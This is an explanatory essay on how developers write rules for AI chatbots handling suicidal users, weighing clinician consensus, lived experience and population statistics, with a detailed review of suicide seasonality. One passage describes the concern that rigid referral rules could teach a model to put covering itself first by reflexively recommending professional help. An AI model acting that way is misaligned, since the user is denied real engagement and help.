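# Expert opinion, lived experience and population statistics in writing rules for how AI handles sensitive conversations

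## What a behaviour rule contains and what evidence it rests on

People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, eating disorders and delusions. The companies that build the chatbots write behaviour rules, which are written instructions, rating guides or thresholds that fix what a model should do in a type of situation. Examples include the instruction "Never supply a method of self-harm" and a setting that shows a helpline banner once a risk score passes a certain level.

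Conversations that suggest a risk of suicide are a small share of a very large total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

Developers can draw on three kinds of evidence when they write the rules: the judgment of clinicians, the accounts of people who have been through a suicidal crisis or close to one, and epidemiology, the study of how often illness and death occur in a population and in whom. These sources sometimes conflict, and the developer then has to decide which to follow.

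### What developers write

The most visible document is the specification, a public statement of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sorts the specification's contents into hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override; defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else; decision rubrics, which list considerations to weigh in unclear cases; and short worked examples, usually a prompt with one compliant and one non-compliant reply.

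The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a hard rule. Much of the guidance on tone, and on offering crisis resources "when appropriate", sits at a lower level that a user's explicit instruction can override. Worked examples partly clarify vague phrases like "when appropriate". In one, a user who has lost his job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. He has not mentioned suicide, but OpenAI counts it as a violation to name a hardware store. In another, a user says they might kill themselves, and the model replies that it is not a therapist and passes on a lifeline. OpenAI counts this as a violation too, so a referral alone does not satisfy the specification.

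Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that fixed rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they worry about what else a model learns from them. Their example is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model that has to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself first, and then act that way in other situations.

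Developers publish less of their working material, which includes:

- Taxonomies. This is OpenAI's word for detailed internal guides that describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the replies the company does and does not want.
- Rubrics, the scoring guides by which people or models grade a response. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked psychiatrists to score replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Two concerned harm (how severe, how likely) and six concerned quality, among them correctness, empathy and whether the reply was clear about the limits of an AI.
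- System prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins.
- Classifiers, models that label a message or conversation, for example as showing suicide risk. A classifier typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the product reacts. That cut-off is a behaviour rule even though it contains no words.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, separates a model layer, a product layer and a policy layer, and the same intention can appear in more than one. A developer who wants people in crisis to reach a helpline can train the model to mention one, design a banner beside the chat, or write a procedure for passing the conversation to a human reviewer, and any of these measures can fail while the others work.

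### From a clinician's judgement to a model's reply

Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without them. A psychologist would recognise this as a possible indirect sign of suicidal thinking and have an idea of what to say. Getting a model to respond in a similar way takes several steps, and companies differ in the details.

1. Staff write the category down. The taxonomy states that indirect remarks of this kind count, and describes a good reply and a bad one. Outside clinicians may review the definitions.
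2. Clinicians write ideal replies to sample messages, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like them.
3. Clinicians rate or compare replies that the model has produced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which reply a rater would prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the comparisons themselves.
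4. People label messages as safe or unsafe, and the developer trains classifiers on the labels.
5. The developer tests the result. Clinicians grade a sample, and other language models can grade far more replies against the written policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of this automated kind, with separate ones for self-harm intent and self-harm instructions.

Tests need to include harmless messages as well as alarming ones, because otherwise a model that refused every request about suicide would get a perfect score. Anthropic therefore uses three groups of test messages: messages that show clear risk, benign requests such as questions about prevention research, and messages where the user's intent is unclear.

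A few clinicians can greatly influence a model trained this way. Jafari and colleagues point to work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to fit a model to a specialised task. If one psychologist wrote a few hundred of them, the model would pick up her habits of phrasing and tolerance for risk along with her knowledge. When raters differ, the standard response is to average their scores. Inter-rater agreement measures how often, or how far beyond chance, different raters give the same judgement of the same item. If two psychiatrists each mark the same 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable and match on 80, their raw agreement is 80%.

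Rules also draw on the opinions of people other than clinicians. Anthropic says it bases its idea of an "appropriate" answer on ordinary people's feedback about how Claude should act, data it generates from its own thinking about Claude's character, and advice from in-house experts. A model can still behave badly even when a rule is well founded. OpenAI describes its specification as a target and acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation.

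### The three sources

Clinician consensus is what most practitioners in a field say is right, whether or not anyone has tested it, such as "Take every mention of suicide seriously." A developer can gather it by hiring clinicians as writers and raters, or by sending a draft to a professional body, as OpenAI did when the American Psychological Association reviewed its principles for users under 18. Folk wisdom is a belief that practitioners pass on because of experience or repetition, with no study behind it, such as the belief that suicides peak in December, when US suicides are usually at their lowest. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a clinician who writes an ideal reply does not normally mark which sentences rest on a trial and which on something a supervisor once told her.

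Lived experience is the knowledge of people who have had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide, cared for someone at risk, or lost someone to suicide. These groups know different things. For example, a man who survived an attempt can describe how a stranger's questions felt that night, and a bereaved mother can describe what her family could and could not see beforehand.

Population statistics are counts and rates of an outcome in a defined group over a defined time, for example suicide deaths per 100,000 residents in a year. A few related terms come up constantly:

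- A base rate is the share of a group that has a condition before anyone knows anything about the individual. OpenAI's 0.15% is a base rate for signs of suicidal planning among a week's users. It is not a base rate for attempts.
- Relative risk is the risk in one group or period divided by the risk in another. If 20 people per 100,000 die in one group and 10 per 100,000 in another, the relative risk is 2, although in both groups more than 99.9% survive.
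- Suicidal ideation is thinking about suicide, as distinct from attempting it or dying by it. It can be passive, as when someone wishes not to wake up, or active, as when someone considers killing themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move both ways along this range, sometimes within a single conversation.
- A false positive is a case that a person or classifier flags as at risk when it is not, for example a novelist drafting a death scene. When the condition is rare, false positives can outnumber true ones even if the test is good.

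What counts as a false positive depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the helpline banner appears for fiction centred on suicide and for users who want to help somebody else, so it is not an error when a novelist writing about suicide sees it. It would be a false positive only if the classifier were meant to detect users who are themselves in danger.

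The same protocol credits in-house expertise, outside partners, "evidence-based frameworks" and observed usage for the approach as a whole, but does not link them to particular instructions. Examining a single rule shows why those links matter.

### Four claims inside one rule

A behaviour rule might say "give a helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide". This rule calls for a crisis referral, which means giving the user contact details for a helpline or emergency service. In the United States the usual one is 988, by call or text. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a helpline, or crisis line, as "a confidential service" that connects people in distress with trained listeners. Real rules are similar. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, the chatbot Pi directs users to local crisis resources whenever the system detects suicide-related content.

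The rule looks like one instruction, but a developer who adopts it accepts at least four claims.

The descriptive claim is about how many users who mention suicide are at risk. OpenAI's 0.15% figure does not answer this, because it is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT that week. The people who mention suicide include students writing essays, nurses, grieving relatives and people who have just watched a film. "At risk" also needs a definition, because knowing what share of them will feel worse tonight does not establish what share will attempt suicide within a year.

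The rule also rests on a causal claim, that a user who receives the crisis line number ends up safer or less distressed than the same user would have been without it. Anthropic tells Claude's users, on a help page about crisis lines, that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress. If that is true, it still covers only the last step, because the user has to notice the number, decide to contact the service and get through before any counselling happens. A rule about displaying numbers could therefore achieve very little even if every call did some good.

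A third claim concerns how users feel when they are given a helpline number. One user may take it as a sign of concern, another as a way of ending the conversation. A third may see it as a threat. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people with lived experience avoid helplines for fear of involuntary psychiatric detention. These reactions also affect the causal claim, because a user who feels dismissed may close the chat and contact nobody.

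The last claim is a value judgement about how much annoyance is acceptable for each person helped. A developer can use data to find out how many people the rule annoys and how many it helps, but not to decide how to trade one against the other. OpenAI says more generally of its own models that intelligence alone does not reveal which trade-offs to make.

Some arithmetic shows how the pieces fit together. Let *p* be the share of users mentioning suicide who are at risk, *h* the chance that the number helps such a user, *a* the chance that it annoys a user who is not at risk, and *k* how many annoyed users one helped user outweighs. The rule does more good than harm when

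*p* × *h* × *k* > (1 − *p*) × *a*

In an invented example, *p* is 1%, *h* is 2% and *a* is 25%. Of 10,000 users who mention suicide, 100 are at risk, and the number helps 2 of them. It annoys 2,475 of the other 9,900. The rule is then worth having if helping one person outweighs annoying about 1,240. Many people would readily accept that, because the help might save a life. But someone who set *k* at 100 would reject the rule even while accepting the same figures.

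The model is crude because it counts mild irritation and a lasting reluctance to confide in anyone as equal harms. The figure for *h* must also be net of the people at risk whom the referral drives away. If the rule drives away more of them than it helps, *h* is negative and no value of *k* can justify the rule.

Sources often seem to conflict because they address different parts of this inequality. A psychiatrist might want the number in every reply, a survivor of an attempt might have found it cold, and an epidemiologist might object that few of the people who see it are in danger. All three could be right, because the psychiatrist is talking about *h* and *k*, the survivor about how the number is received, and the epidemiologist about *p*. They may still disagree about the rule, but none of them has refuted the others' evidence. The December belief and the death counts, however, concern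 the same quantity, so they cannot both be correct.

Asking whether to trust the clinician, the survivor or the statistician is too coarse, because a developer needs to know which of them has relevant evidence for each claim in a rule, how good that evidence is, and what to do when none of them has any.

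## Suicide and the calendar: what the studies find

Suicides in the United States clearly do not peak in December. Death certificates carry dates, so this belief is easier to test than most of those behind a behaviour rule. The wider research is harder to summarise because different studies count deaths, attempts, hospital visits or suicidal thoughts, and these do not rise and fall together.

### Who holds the belief

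*What's Behind the Holiday-Suicide Myth* describes a January 2023 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked 1,657 US adults which of five months has the largest number of suicides. Eighty-one percent chose December. The other options were April, June, August and October, all of which typically had higher daily rates over the previous 20 years. Random guessing would have put December at about 20%, so most respondents shared a mistaken belief rather than guessing.

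The Annenberg Public Policy Center has also counted newspaper stories that link suicide with the holidays since the 1999–2000 holiday season. Its researchers search two news databases for stories published from mid-November to the end of January and code each one as supporting or debunking the link. In 2022–23, 14 stories supported it and 21 debunked it. The next season, 15 supported it and 11 debunked it, according to the center's *Suicide Rate Is Low During the Holidays, but the Holiday-Suicide Myth Persists*.

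The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Lowest Suicide Rate Is in December* reports that in 2024–25, 19 stories supported the belief that suicides rise over the holidays and 82 disputed it. Of those 82, 80 were the same advice column, reprinted across the country. Counting the column once leaves 3 stories disputing the belief. Debunking stories have outnumbered supporting ones in only 10 of the 26 seasons.

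Many of the supporting stories quote people who deal with suicide at work. In November 2024 the sheriff's office in Dodge County, Nebraska, told a local paper that suicides and attempts have historically risen between Thanksgiving and New Year. Police in Annapolis said much the same while promoting an event where residents could hand in guns. A security officer in Miami-Dade County described a "suicide season" running from October to late January. These people presumably do attend deaths in December, but that experience doesn't show whether suicides are more common in December than in July.

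Clinicians' views are less clear, because no published survey seems to have covered which month they think is worst. Surveys of health workers' knowledge test other beliefs. In *Survey of knowledge, self-efficacy, and attitudes toward suicide prevention among nursing staff*, 64% of 778 nursing staff gave the wrong answer on whether more women than men die by suicide. Clinical staff can therefore be wrong about basic counts, but this result doesn't show what they believe about December.

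Some indirect evidence links the belief to clinicians. Schneider, Liwinski and colleagues (2023), in *Who is afraid of Christmas*, write that leading psychiatric institutions repeatedly get requests to comment on an assumed "Christmas surge". They trace the idea to older psychoanalytic papers, including one from 1955 called "The holiday syndrome". Journalists expect clinicians to confirm the belief, but the people known to hold it today are members of the public, reporters and local officials. Citing it as proof that psychologists get suicide wrong therefore goes beyond the evidence.

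### When people die

The Annenberg rankings use the average number of suicides per day so that longer months do not rank higher just because they have more days. The data are provisional and come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

| Year | Highest | Second highest | January | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | June | May | 8th | 11th | 12th |
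| 2023 | August | July | 5th | 11th | 12th |
| 2024 | August | July | 9th | 11th | 12th |

December ranked lowest every time. January's rank varied, and in 2023 it was in the upper half, so "December is low" is a safer statement than "winter is low". *More evidence that mass shootings are suicidal acts* (Powell, 2026) reports newer research that also puts the national peak in summer.

The low American suicide rate in December could be due to Christmas or to winter. To separate the two, Dan Romer, Annenberg's research director, looked at Australia, where Christmas falls in summer. Australian suicide rates are higher from November to March, highest in January and February, and lowest in June, at the start of winter. He concludes that the American pattern is mostly seasonal. A chatbot that tells an Australian user that suicides are lowest in December is therefore wrong.

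Seasonal patterns of suicide in the Southern Hemisphere are not always the reverse of those in the Northern Hemisphere. *Seasonality of suicide* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found two peaks in Brazil, in April and October, and a low in January, the middle of summer, although the Annenberg Public Policy Center says Brazil follows the Australian pattern. South Africa did follow that pattern, with a peak in January and a low in June.

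Yu and colleagues have the best data on the size of the seasonal swing. They analyzed 1.1 million suicides in 354 communities across 12 countries, fitted a smooth yearly curve to the weekly counts, and divided the risk in the highest week by the risk in the lowest. This peak-to-trough ratio ranged from 1.05 to 1.47, with Romania highest and South Korea next at 1.45. It was below 1.2 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The swing was larger in colder places and in places with more old people, and smaller where unemployment was high.

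Suicides peaked in April or May in most of the northern countries, but in June and August in the American rankings. Yu and colleagues had only six years of US data, and they smoothed it, so either the period or the method could explain the difference. In both sources, the low point comes around the turn of the year.

Daily patterns in suicide differ from monthly ones. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Association of holidays and the day of the week with suicide risk*, analysed 1.7 million suicides in 26 countries between 1971 and 2019. They adjusted for season and temperature, so their results show whether the number of suicides on a given day is unusual for the time of year.

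- Mondays were the worst weekday everywhere, though not by much. Compared with Wednesday, the relative risk ran from 1.02 in Costa Rica to 1.17 in Chile. Weekends were the safest days in most of North America, Europe and Asia, but risk rose at weekends in South and Central America, Finland and South Africa.
- On New Year's Day risk went up in most countries, with relative risks from 0.93 in Japan to 1.93 in Chile.
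- On Christmas Day the results scattered, from 0.54 in Switzerland to 1.89 in South Africa. Risk generally fell in North America and Europe, though the statistical evidence for the fall was weak.

The extreme values deserve some suspicion. Chile's figure comes from one city and only seven New Year's Days, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.31 to 2.85. The main analysis uses US data only from 2001 to 2006, because the national statistics agency later stopped publishing exact dates of death. The Monday effect also depends on accurate records. Lee and colleagues simulated what would happen if some suicides recorded on Mondays had really occurred on other days, and the overall peak disappeared once the error reached 20%. In its press release for the study, BMJ Group said that risk rises on New Year's Day "in all countries", but the Japanese estimate does not support this.

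Hofstra, Elfeddali and colleagues (2018), in *Springtime Peaks and Christmas Troughs*, examined all 33,224 suicides in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2015. They found an average of 2.33 a day on 25 and 26 December, 42% below the 4.02 a day on other December days. Over the 21 years, about 98 people died by suicide on those two dates, roughly 70 fewer than the approximately 169 expected at the usual December rate. Numbers then jumped on 1 January and stayed high for the first weeks of the year.

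One possible explanation is that some people put off suicide over the holiday and lose hope when the new year brings no change, which Lee and colleagues discuss as the "broken-promise effect". Heavy drinking at New Year is another. Daily counts cannot settle the question because they do not show whether the people who die in January are the same people who put off suicide over Christmas.

Hospital use follows a similar pattern. Schneider and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found that suicides, attempts and psychiatric emergencies mostly decreased at Christmas, with a few exceptions, such as a Mexican study that found more suicides on 25 December. At their own clinics in Basel, emergency admissions between 2012 and 2021 were about 25% lower at Christmas than on other days. Total admissions were lowest in December and highest in January. Admissions also dipped at Easter, which suggests that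 people avoid hospital on family holidays in general. These figures don't count people in distress who stay at home.

### Teenagers follow the school year

Among adolescents, suicidality is often lowest in summer. *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality* covers American children and adolescents from 2016 to 2021. Compared with January, the rate of visits and admissions was 15% higher in April, 24% higher in October and 37% lower in July. The seasonal variation grew with age, then weakened from age 18, when most people leave school.

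An Irish registry study, *Comparing times of self-harm presentations to hospital emergency departments*, found the same summer low among children and adolescents, along with lower rates in December, when schools close for two weeks. Adolescents came in most often on Mondays. School may cause distress through bullying, pressure to perform and contact with other young people who self-harm, which would make holidays safer. Another plausible explanation is that teachers notice self-harm and send pupils for help. Part of the summer low would then be a drop in detection, and a chatbot in July may be talking to teenagers in trouble whom no adult has spotted.

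Both studies count hospital visits, and the evidence on deaths is thinner. *Temporal Patterns of Engagement and Sentiment in a Suicide Prevention Mobile App* (Gabarron, Massicot and Denecke, 2026) cites US research on people aged 10 to 18 in which suicide deaths peaked in March, April and October. Woo, Okusaga and Postolache reviewed older work in *Seasonality of Suicidal Behavior* (2012). Young people's suicides peaked in spring in one study they describe, in autumn in another, and in both winter and autumn in a third, and they declined to draw a conclusion. Writing the adult summer peak into a rule for users under 18 would be a mistake.

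### When people think about dying

These counts don't measure how people felt, so December might still be the month when people most want to die. Freichel and O'Shea (2023) found something like this in *Suicidality and mood*. They used data from 10,448 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who chose to take a test about self-harm on a public research website between 2012 and 2018. Participants rated their mood, their desire to die and their desire to injure themselves, and did a reaction-time task meant to measure how strongly they associate themselves with death or self-harm.

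The desire to die was highest in December and lowest in June, almost the reverse of the US death counts. Freichel and O'Shea had predicted a peak in spring and early summer, to match the deaths. The reaction-time scores peaked later, in February.

The researchers tested whether a statistical model with a yearly cycle fitted the data better than one without. For the desire to die, the yearly cycle improved the fit in the sample as a whole, but the only subgroup in which it did so was the 3,247 people who had previously attempted suicide. In that group, the average desire to die differed between June and December by 0.36 standard deviations, a small to moderate gap. Among people with no history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the difference was a negligible 0.02. No group showed confirmed seasonality in the desire to self-injure.

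The sample consists of volunteers, mostly young and female, who went looking for a test about self-harm. The study did not follow the same people through the year, so the average could rise in winter because individuals get worse or because the people who visit the website then are more troubled. The data also span only six Decembers.

If the finding holds, deaths peak several months after mood reaches its low point. Freichel and O'Shea suggest that severely depressed people lack the energy to act in midwinter, and that the danger comes in spring, when energy returns before the wish to die has faded. They compare this to the first days on antidepressants and the weeks after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, when risk is also raised. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not measure energy, and they built the model after seeing the results.

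The 2026 study by Gabarron and colleagues seems at first to agree. They analysed three years of logs from SERO, a Swiss suicide prevention app. Users place a marker for their suicidal thoughts at some distance from a symbol of themselves, and the app records the distance from 0 ("close to crisis") to about 25 ("feeling safe"). In their abstract, they report that perceived suffering was lowest in summer.

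Their numbers show the opposite. The average distance was 13.9 in winter and 11.8 in summer, so on the app's own scale users felt closest to crisis in summer and safest in winter. The interpretation seems to have been reversed between the results and the abstract. The users' comments support the reading from the numbers. An automated analysis found them least negative in winter, and they tended to be more negative when the distance was short.

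Read this way, the app data contradict Freichel and O'Shea and are closer to the death counts, but they are weak evidence either way. Season explained about 1% of the variation in distance, and the difference between summer and winter only just reached statistical significance. Most people used the scale once or twice, and some Swiss clinicians recommend the app during treatment, so its users are hardly typical. Still, one study points to December and another to summer, so even the weaker claim that suicidal feelings peak at the end of the year is unsettled. Schneider and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey in which more British respondents said the Christmas season helps their mental health (36%) than said it harms it (26%).

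Findings on the hour of day are somewhat more consistent. Freichel and O'Shea found that the desire to die was highest at around 4 to 5 a.m. SERO users' comments were most negative at 11 p.m. and between 2 and 5 a.m., although their distance scores did not differ reliably by hour. Akkaya-Kalayci, Kapusta and colleagues found in *The association of monthly, diurnal and circadian variations with suicide attempts* (2017) that attempts by young people cluster a little earlier, in the evening up to midnight. Selection matters here too, since someone who opens a self-harm test at 4 a.m. was probably already distressed.

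### How a finding about thoughts became a claim about deaths

Freichel and O'Shea found that the desire to die peaked in December. They collected no data on deaths, and they say repeatedly that deaths peak in spring and early summer. Yet *A systematic review of the association between climate change and suicidality* (Ahmed, Kar and colleagues, 2026) miscites them as evidence that suicide rates "were observed to peak in December". A reader who skims the literature could easily come away believing the myth.

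One sentence earlier, the review cites the same paper among its evidence that suicide rates are highest in spring and early summer. The error also seems to affect the review's count of studies. Ahmed and colleagues classify 41 of their 43 studies as research on suicide deaths and describe the other two as studies of students and adolescents, which implies that they included Freichel and O'Shea's study of website volunteers among the 41.

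Newspapers repeat the myth without a source, but this version appears in a peer-reviewed journal with a reference. A developer who asks a language model to search for evidence on suicide in December could receive this version as a finding. To catch the error, the developer would have to open the cited paper and check which outcome it measured. That check is worth making for any statistic used in a behaviour rule.

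### How much the month is worth

A ratio of 1.2 may sound like a good reason for extra caution. Turning it into deaths makes it look smaller. The US suicide rate in 2024 was 13.7 per 100,000 people, according to the federal figures in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Suicide deaths in the United States rose in 2025, following Trump's return* (2026). Dividing by 12 gives an average of 1.14 per 100,000 per month. If the average lies halfway between the lowest and the highest month, then for a peak-to-trough ratio *r*

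extra deaths in the highest month = 1.14 × 2(*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1)

The table applies this to the smallest and largest ratios that Yu and colleagues found in any country, and to 1.2, the ceiling for the United States. All three rows use the US average rate.

| Ratio | Lowest month, per 100,000 | Highest month, per 100,000 | Difference | One extra death for every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 1.8 million people |
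| 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 0.21 | 480,000 people |
| 1.47 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 0.43 | 230,000 people |

These figures are, if anything, too high, because Yu and colleagues compared the most extreme weeks, and whole months differ less. The difference still matters nationally. With 48,824 suicides in 2024, a ratio of 1.2 would mean about 740 more deaths in the highest month than in the lowest.

The time of year hardly matters for a single conversation. *Suicide risk on Christmas Eve, Christmas Day, New Year's Day*, a meta-analysis, cites a cohort of people who had recently harmed themselves and survived. Over the following year they died by suicide at a rate of 439.1 per 100,000, or about 36.6 per 100,000 per month, which was 37.2 times the rate in a matched general population. If the 1.2 ratio between the highest and lowest months holds for this group, their monthly rate ranges from about 33 to 40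 per 100,000. A person who has recently self-harmed would then have roughly 27 times the risk in the safest month that an average American has in the most dangerous one.

A message to a chatbot is weaker evidence than a documented act of self-harm, and many users who mention suicide have never hurt themselves. The multiplier for what they type is unknown and surely varies. But even if a certain kind of remark raised the risk only fivefold, its effect would still be far larger than that of the date, which multiplies the risk by at most 1.2. Seasonality may be stronger in people who have attempted suicide before, and Freichel and O'Shea found hints of this. Even with the Romanian ratio of 1.47, the figure for recent self-harm would vary by month only between about 30 and 44.

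### Three rules a developer might write

Suppose the first rule is that a model should correct users who say that suicides peak at Christmas. For American users, the data support this well. A good answer would be that US suicides are usually lowest in December and highest in late spring or summer, and that many people nevertheless find the holidays hard. The answer has to specify the country because Australia's pattern differs, and New Year's Day is an exception in many places. By the arithmetic above, at least about 3,700 Americans die by suicide even in the lowest month, so a user who feels worse in December should not come away thinking that the statistics mean they are not at risk.

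The Annenberg Public Policy Center gives another reason for correcting the belief that suicides rise over the holidays: stories that make suicide seem common can prompt imitation. US recommendations for journalists advise against reporting seasonal increases for this reason. The center describes such contagion as documented, but it does not measure any harm from the holiday claim itself. The same reasoning would count against a model that debunks the myth by announcing a summer suicide season.

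A second rule might make the model more cautious in December, for instance by lowering the score at which a classifier triggers a helpline banner. US death counts don't support this. The only evidence for it would be Freichel and O'Shea's finding about suicidal thoughts, which is modest, comes from volunteers and conflicts with the app data. Moving the extra caution to July would fit adult deaths better but adolescent hospital visits worse, and in either month the date adds very little to what the user has said. There is also no reason for the model to be less cautious in December. If a user says that Christmas without their father is unbearable, the model should respond to that, regardless of seasonal statistics.

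Showing the suicide lifeline number may be the only part of this rule worth keeping, and there is reason to do it all year. In an August 2025 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 12% of US adults could name 988 as the lifeline without a prompt.

The third rule concerns how many counsellors a helpline schedules, or how many human reviewers a company keeps on duty for conversations its model passes on. Small ratios matter here because planners work with totals. If demand rises by 10%, a service that handles 10,000 contacts a month must handle another 1,000. Hofstra and colleagues recommend having services available in spring and early January, and the Basel admissions also point to January. Akkaya-Kalayci and colleagues want helplines for young people staffed in the late evening. Based on Lee and colleagues' results, planners would also add Mondays and New Year's Day.

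All of this advice infers demand from deaths, attempts or admissions, but the number of people who contact a helpline may not follow any of these. In Brevard County, Florida, mental health calls to an emergency line rose in relative terms over Thanksgiving weekend in 2024 while total calls fell. Publicity and habit also affect how many people call. Contacts to 988 are still growing four years after its launch, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), whereas suicide deaths rose by only about 250 in 2025 after two years of decline. A helpline's own call records, by hour and date, are a better guide to demand than any mortality study. An AI company also knows when its users see the helpline banner, and it could share those times with the helplines it refers users to.

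## How clinical experience and population figures each mislead

A psychologist's clinical experience and a death register are both samples, because she knows only the patients who came to her and the register covers only people who died. Knowing whom a sample leaves out often makes it possible to tell in which direction it will mislead.

### Whom clinicians see

Suppose 100 people develop a condition every month. Ninety recover after one month, and ten stay ill for 24. Once the numbers settle, a clinic that treats them all has 90 short cases and 240 long ones (10 new ones a month for 24 months). Long cases are 10% of the people who fall ill but 240 of the 330 on the books, or about 73%. In general,

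share of the caseload = share of new cases × duration ÷ average duration of all new cases

which here is 10% × 24 ÷ 3.3. A clinician who went by her current patients would also badly overestimate how long the condition lasts. The average new case lasts 3.3 months, but the average patient in the clinic on a given day has an illness that lasts 17.7 months from start to finish.

Lilienfeld and Lynn, in *Errors/Biases in Clinical Decision Making*, call this mistake the clinician's illusion, a term they credit to Cohen and Cohen (1984). In their example, psychologists and psychiatrists believed for decades that schizophrenia essentially always got worse, until controlled studies found that many patients living in the community stayed stable or improved. Clinicians had missed this because they kept seeing the patients who relapsed and seldom saw those who were doing well.

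Psychotherapy has the same skew. Most patients attend few sessions, but therapists spend most of their time with the minority who stay. *The clinician's illusion and the psychotherapy practice* (1994) models how caseloads develop. In the model, a practice reaches a stable mix of cases fairly quickly and then has limited room for new patients. More years of practice may therefore do little to correct a therapist's impression of the typical patient.

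If a developer asks such a therapist to write an ideal reply to "I don't want to be here anymore", she may well be thinking of patients whose suicidal thoughts have come and gone for years. A reply built around long-term treatment would suit them, but it might be less suitable for someone having one terrible night after a breakup. Nobody seems to have measured how long suicidal episodes last among chatbot users, so the size of the mismatch is unknown.

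Fewer than half of those who die by suicide visit primary care in the month before, and only a fifth are in contact with specialist mental health care, according to *Effects of the Mental Health First Aid for the suicidal person course*. A psychiatrist's idea of what comes before a suicide therefore rests on a minority of suicides. Turner, Pisani and colleagues (2022) add in *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* that many people who die by suicide have never expressed suicidal thoughts or intent.

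Turner and colleagues argue that emergency staff can underestimate the risk of suicide because they see so much suicidality that they become desensitised to it. A long-term therapist might instead overestimate the risk, so a developer who hires clinicians should record where they work as well as their profession.

Memory distorts the sample further. Lilienfeld and Lynn describe a clinician whose last five patients with panic disorder also had symptoms of an eating disorder. She will probably overestimate how often the two occur together. They similarly explain that people believe suicides rise at full moon because they remember the strange nights with a full moon and forget the quiet ones. Doctors' estimates of how common diseases are vary considerably, and *Bayesian reasoning in residents’ preliminary diagnoses* suggests this may be because doctors are influenced by their own patients and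 especially memorable cases.

Clinicians are especially likely to remember a patient's death, and hindsight makes the signs look obvious. A therapist whose patient died by suicide a week after giving away his guitar may want the model to treat giving away possessions as a warning sign. She has no reason to remember the people who give things away and live, but whether the model should follow her rule depends on how many of them there are.

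Clinicians can also misjudge what helped. People tend to seek therapy when they feel worst, so many would feel better a few months later with or without treatment. Lilienfeld and Lynn warn that a practitioner who overlooks this will credit the treatment. Clinicians can make the same mistake about a favourite phrase or a helpline card. A randomised trial accounts for this improvement because it happens in the comparison group too.

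### When intuition deserves trust

Clinical judgement still has value. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when a professional's intuition is likely to be sound. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

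In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. This requires stable links between the cues a person can pick up and what happens next, and a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, but could not at first explain how. When researchers went through specific incidents with them, the nurses identified the cues, several of which were missing from the medical literature. A developer can use the same method with a crisis counsellor, since asking her to go through a conversation that went wrong will probably reveal more than asking her for general rules.

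Quick feedback can also teach the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Confidence does not make up for the absence of these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate.

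One of the skills developers want from clinicians is judging how a patient will react to a remark. A therapist who asks "Have you thought about how your family would feel?" sees within seconds whether the patient opens up or goes quiet, and she has thousands of such exchanges to learn from. This feedback is incomplete, because a patient may nod politely and never come back. Her skill may also transfer imperfectly to text, where she can't see a face or hear a voice. Still, an experienced therapist deserves a good deal of trust on whether a reply sounds cold or preachy, and a counsellor who has worked on a text line probably deserves more.

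The other skill is forecasting a death, and clinicians get little useful feedback on it. In the cohort mentioned earlier, 439.1 per 100,000 people died by suicide in the year after harming themselves. A clinician who saw 100 such patients a year could expect about 13 deaths in a 30-year career. She would not hear of all of them, since patients move away or change doctors. If she expected a patient to die, arranged help, and he lived, she could not tell whether the help had worked or the forecast had been wrong. And if she called every patient safe, she would be right more than 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues cite this high accuracy as one reason why clinicians keep trusting risk categories that predict poorly.

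Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some judgements in one's field but not others, which they consider normal among professionals. Psychotherapists, one of their examples, get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The danger is that the confidence they earn from short-term judgements carries over to long-term ones.

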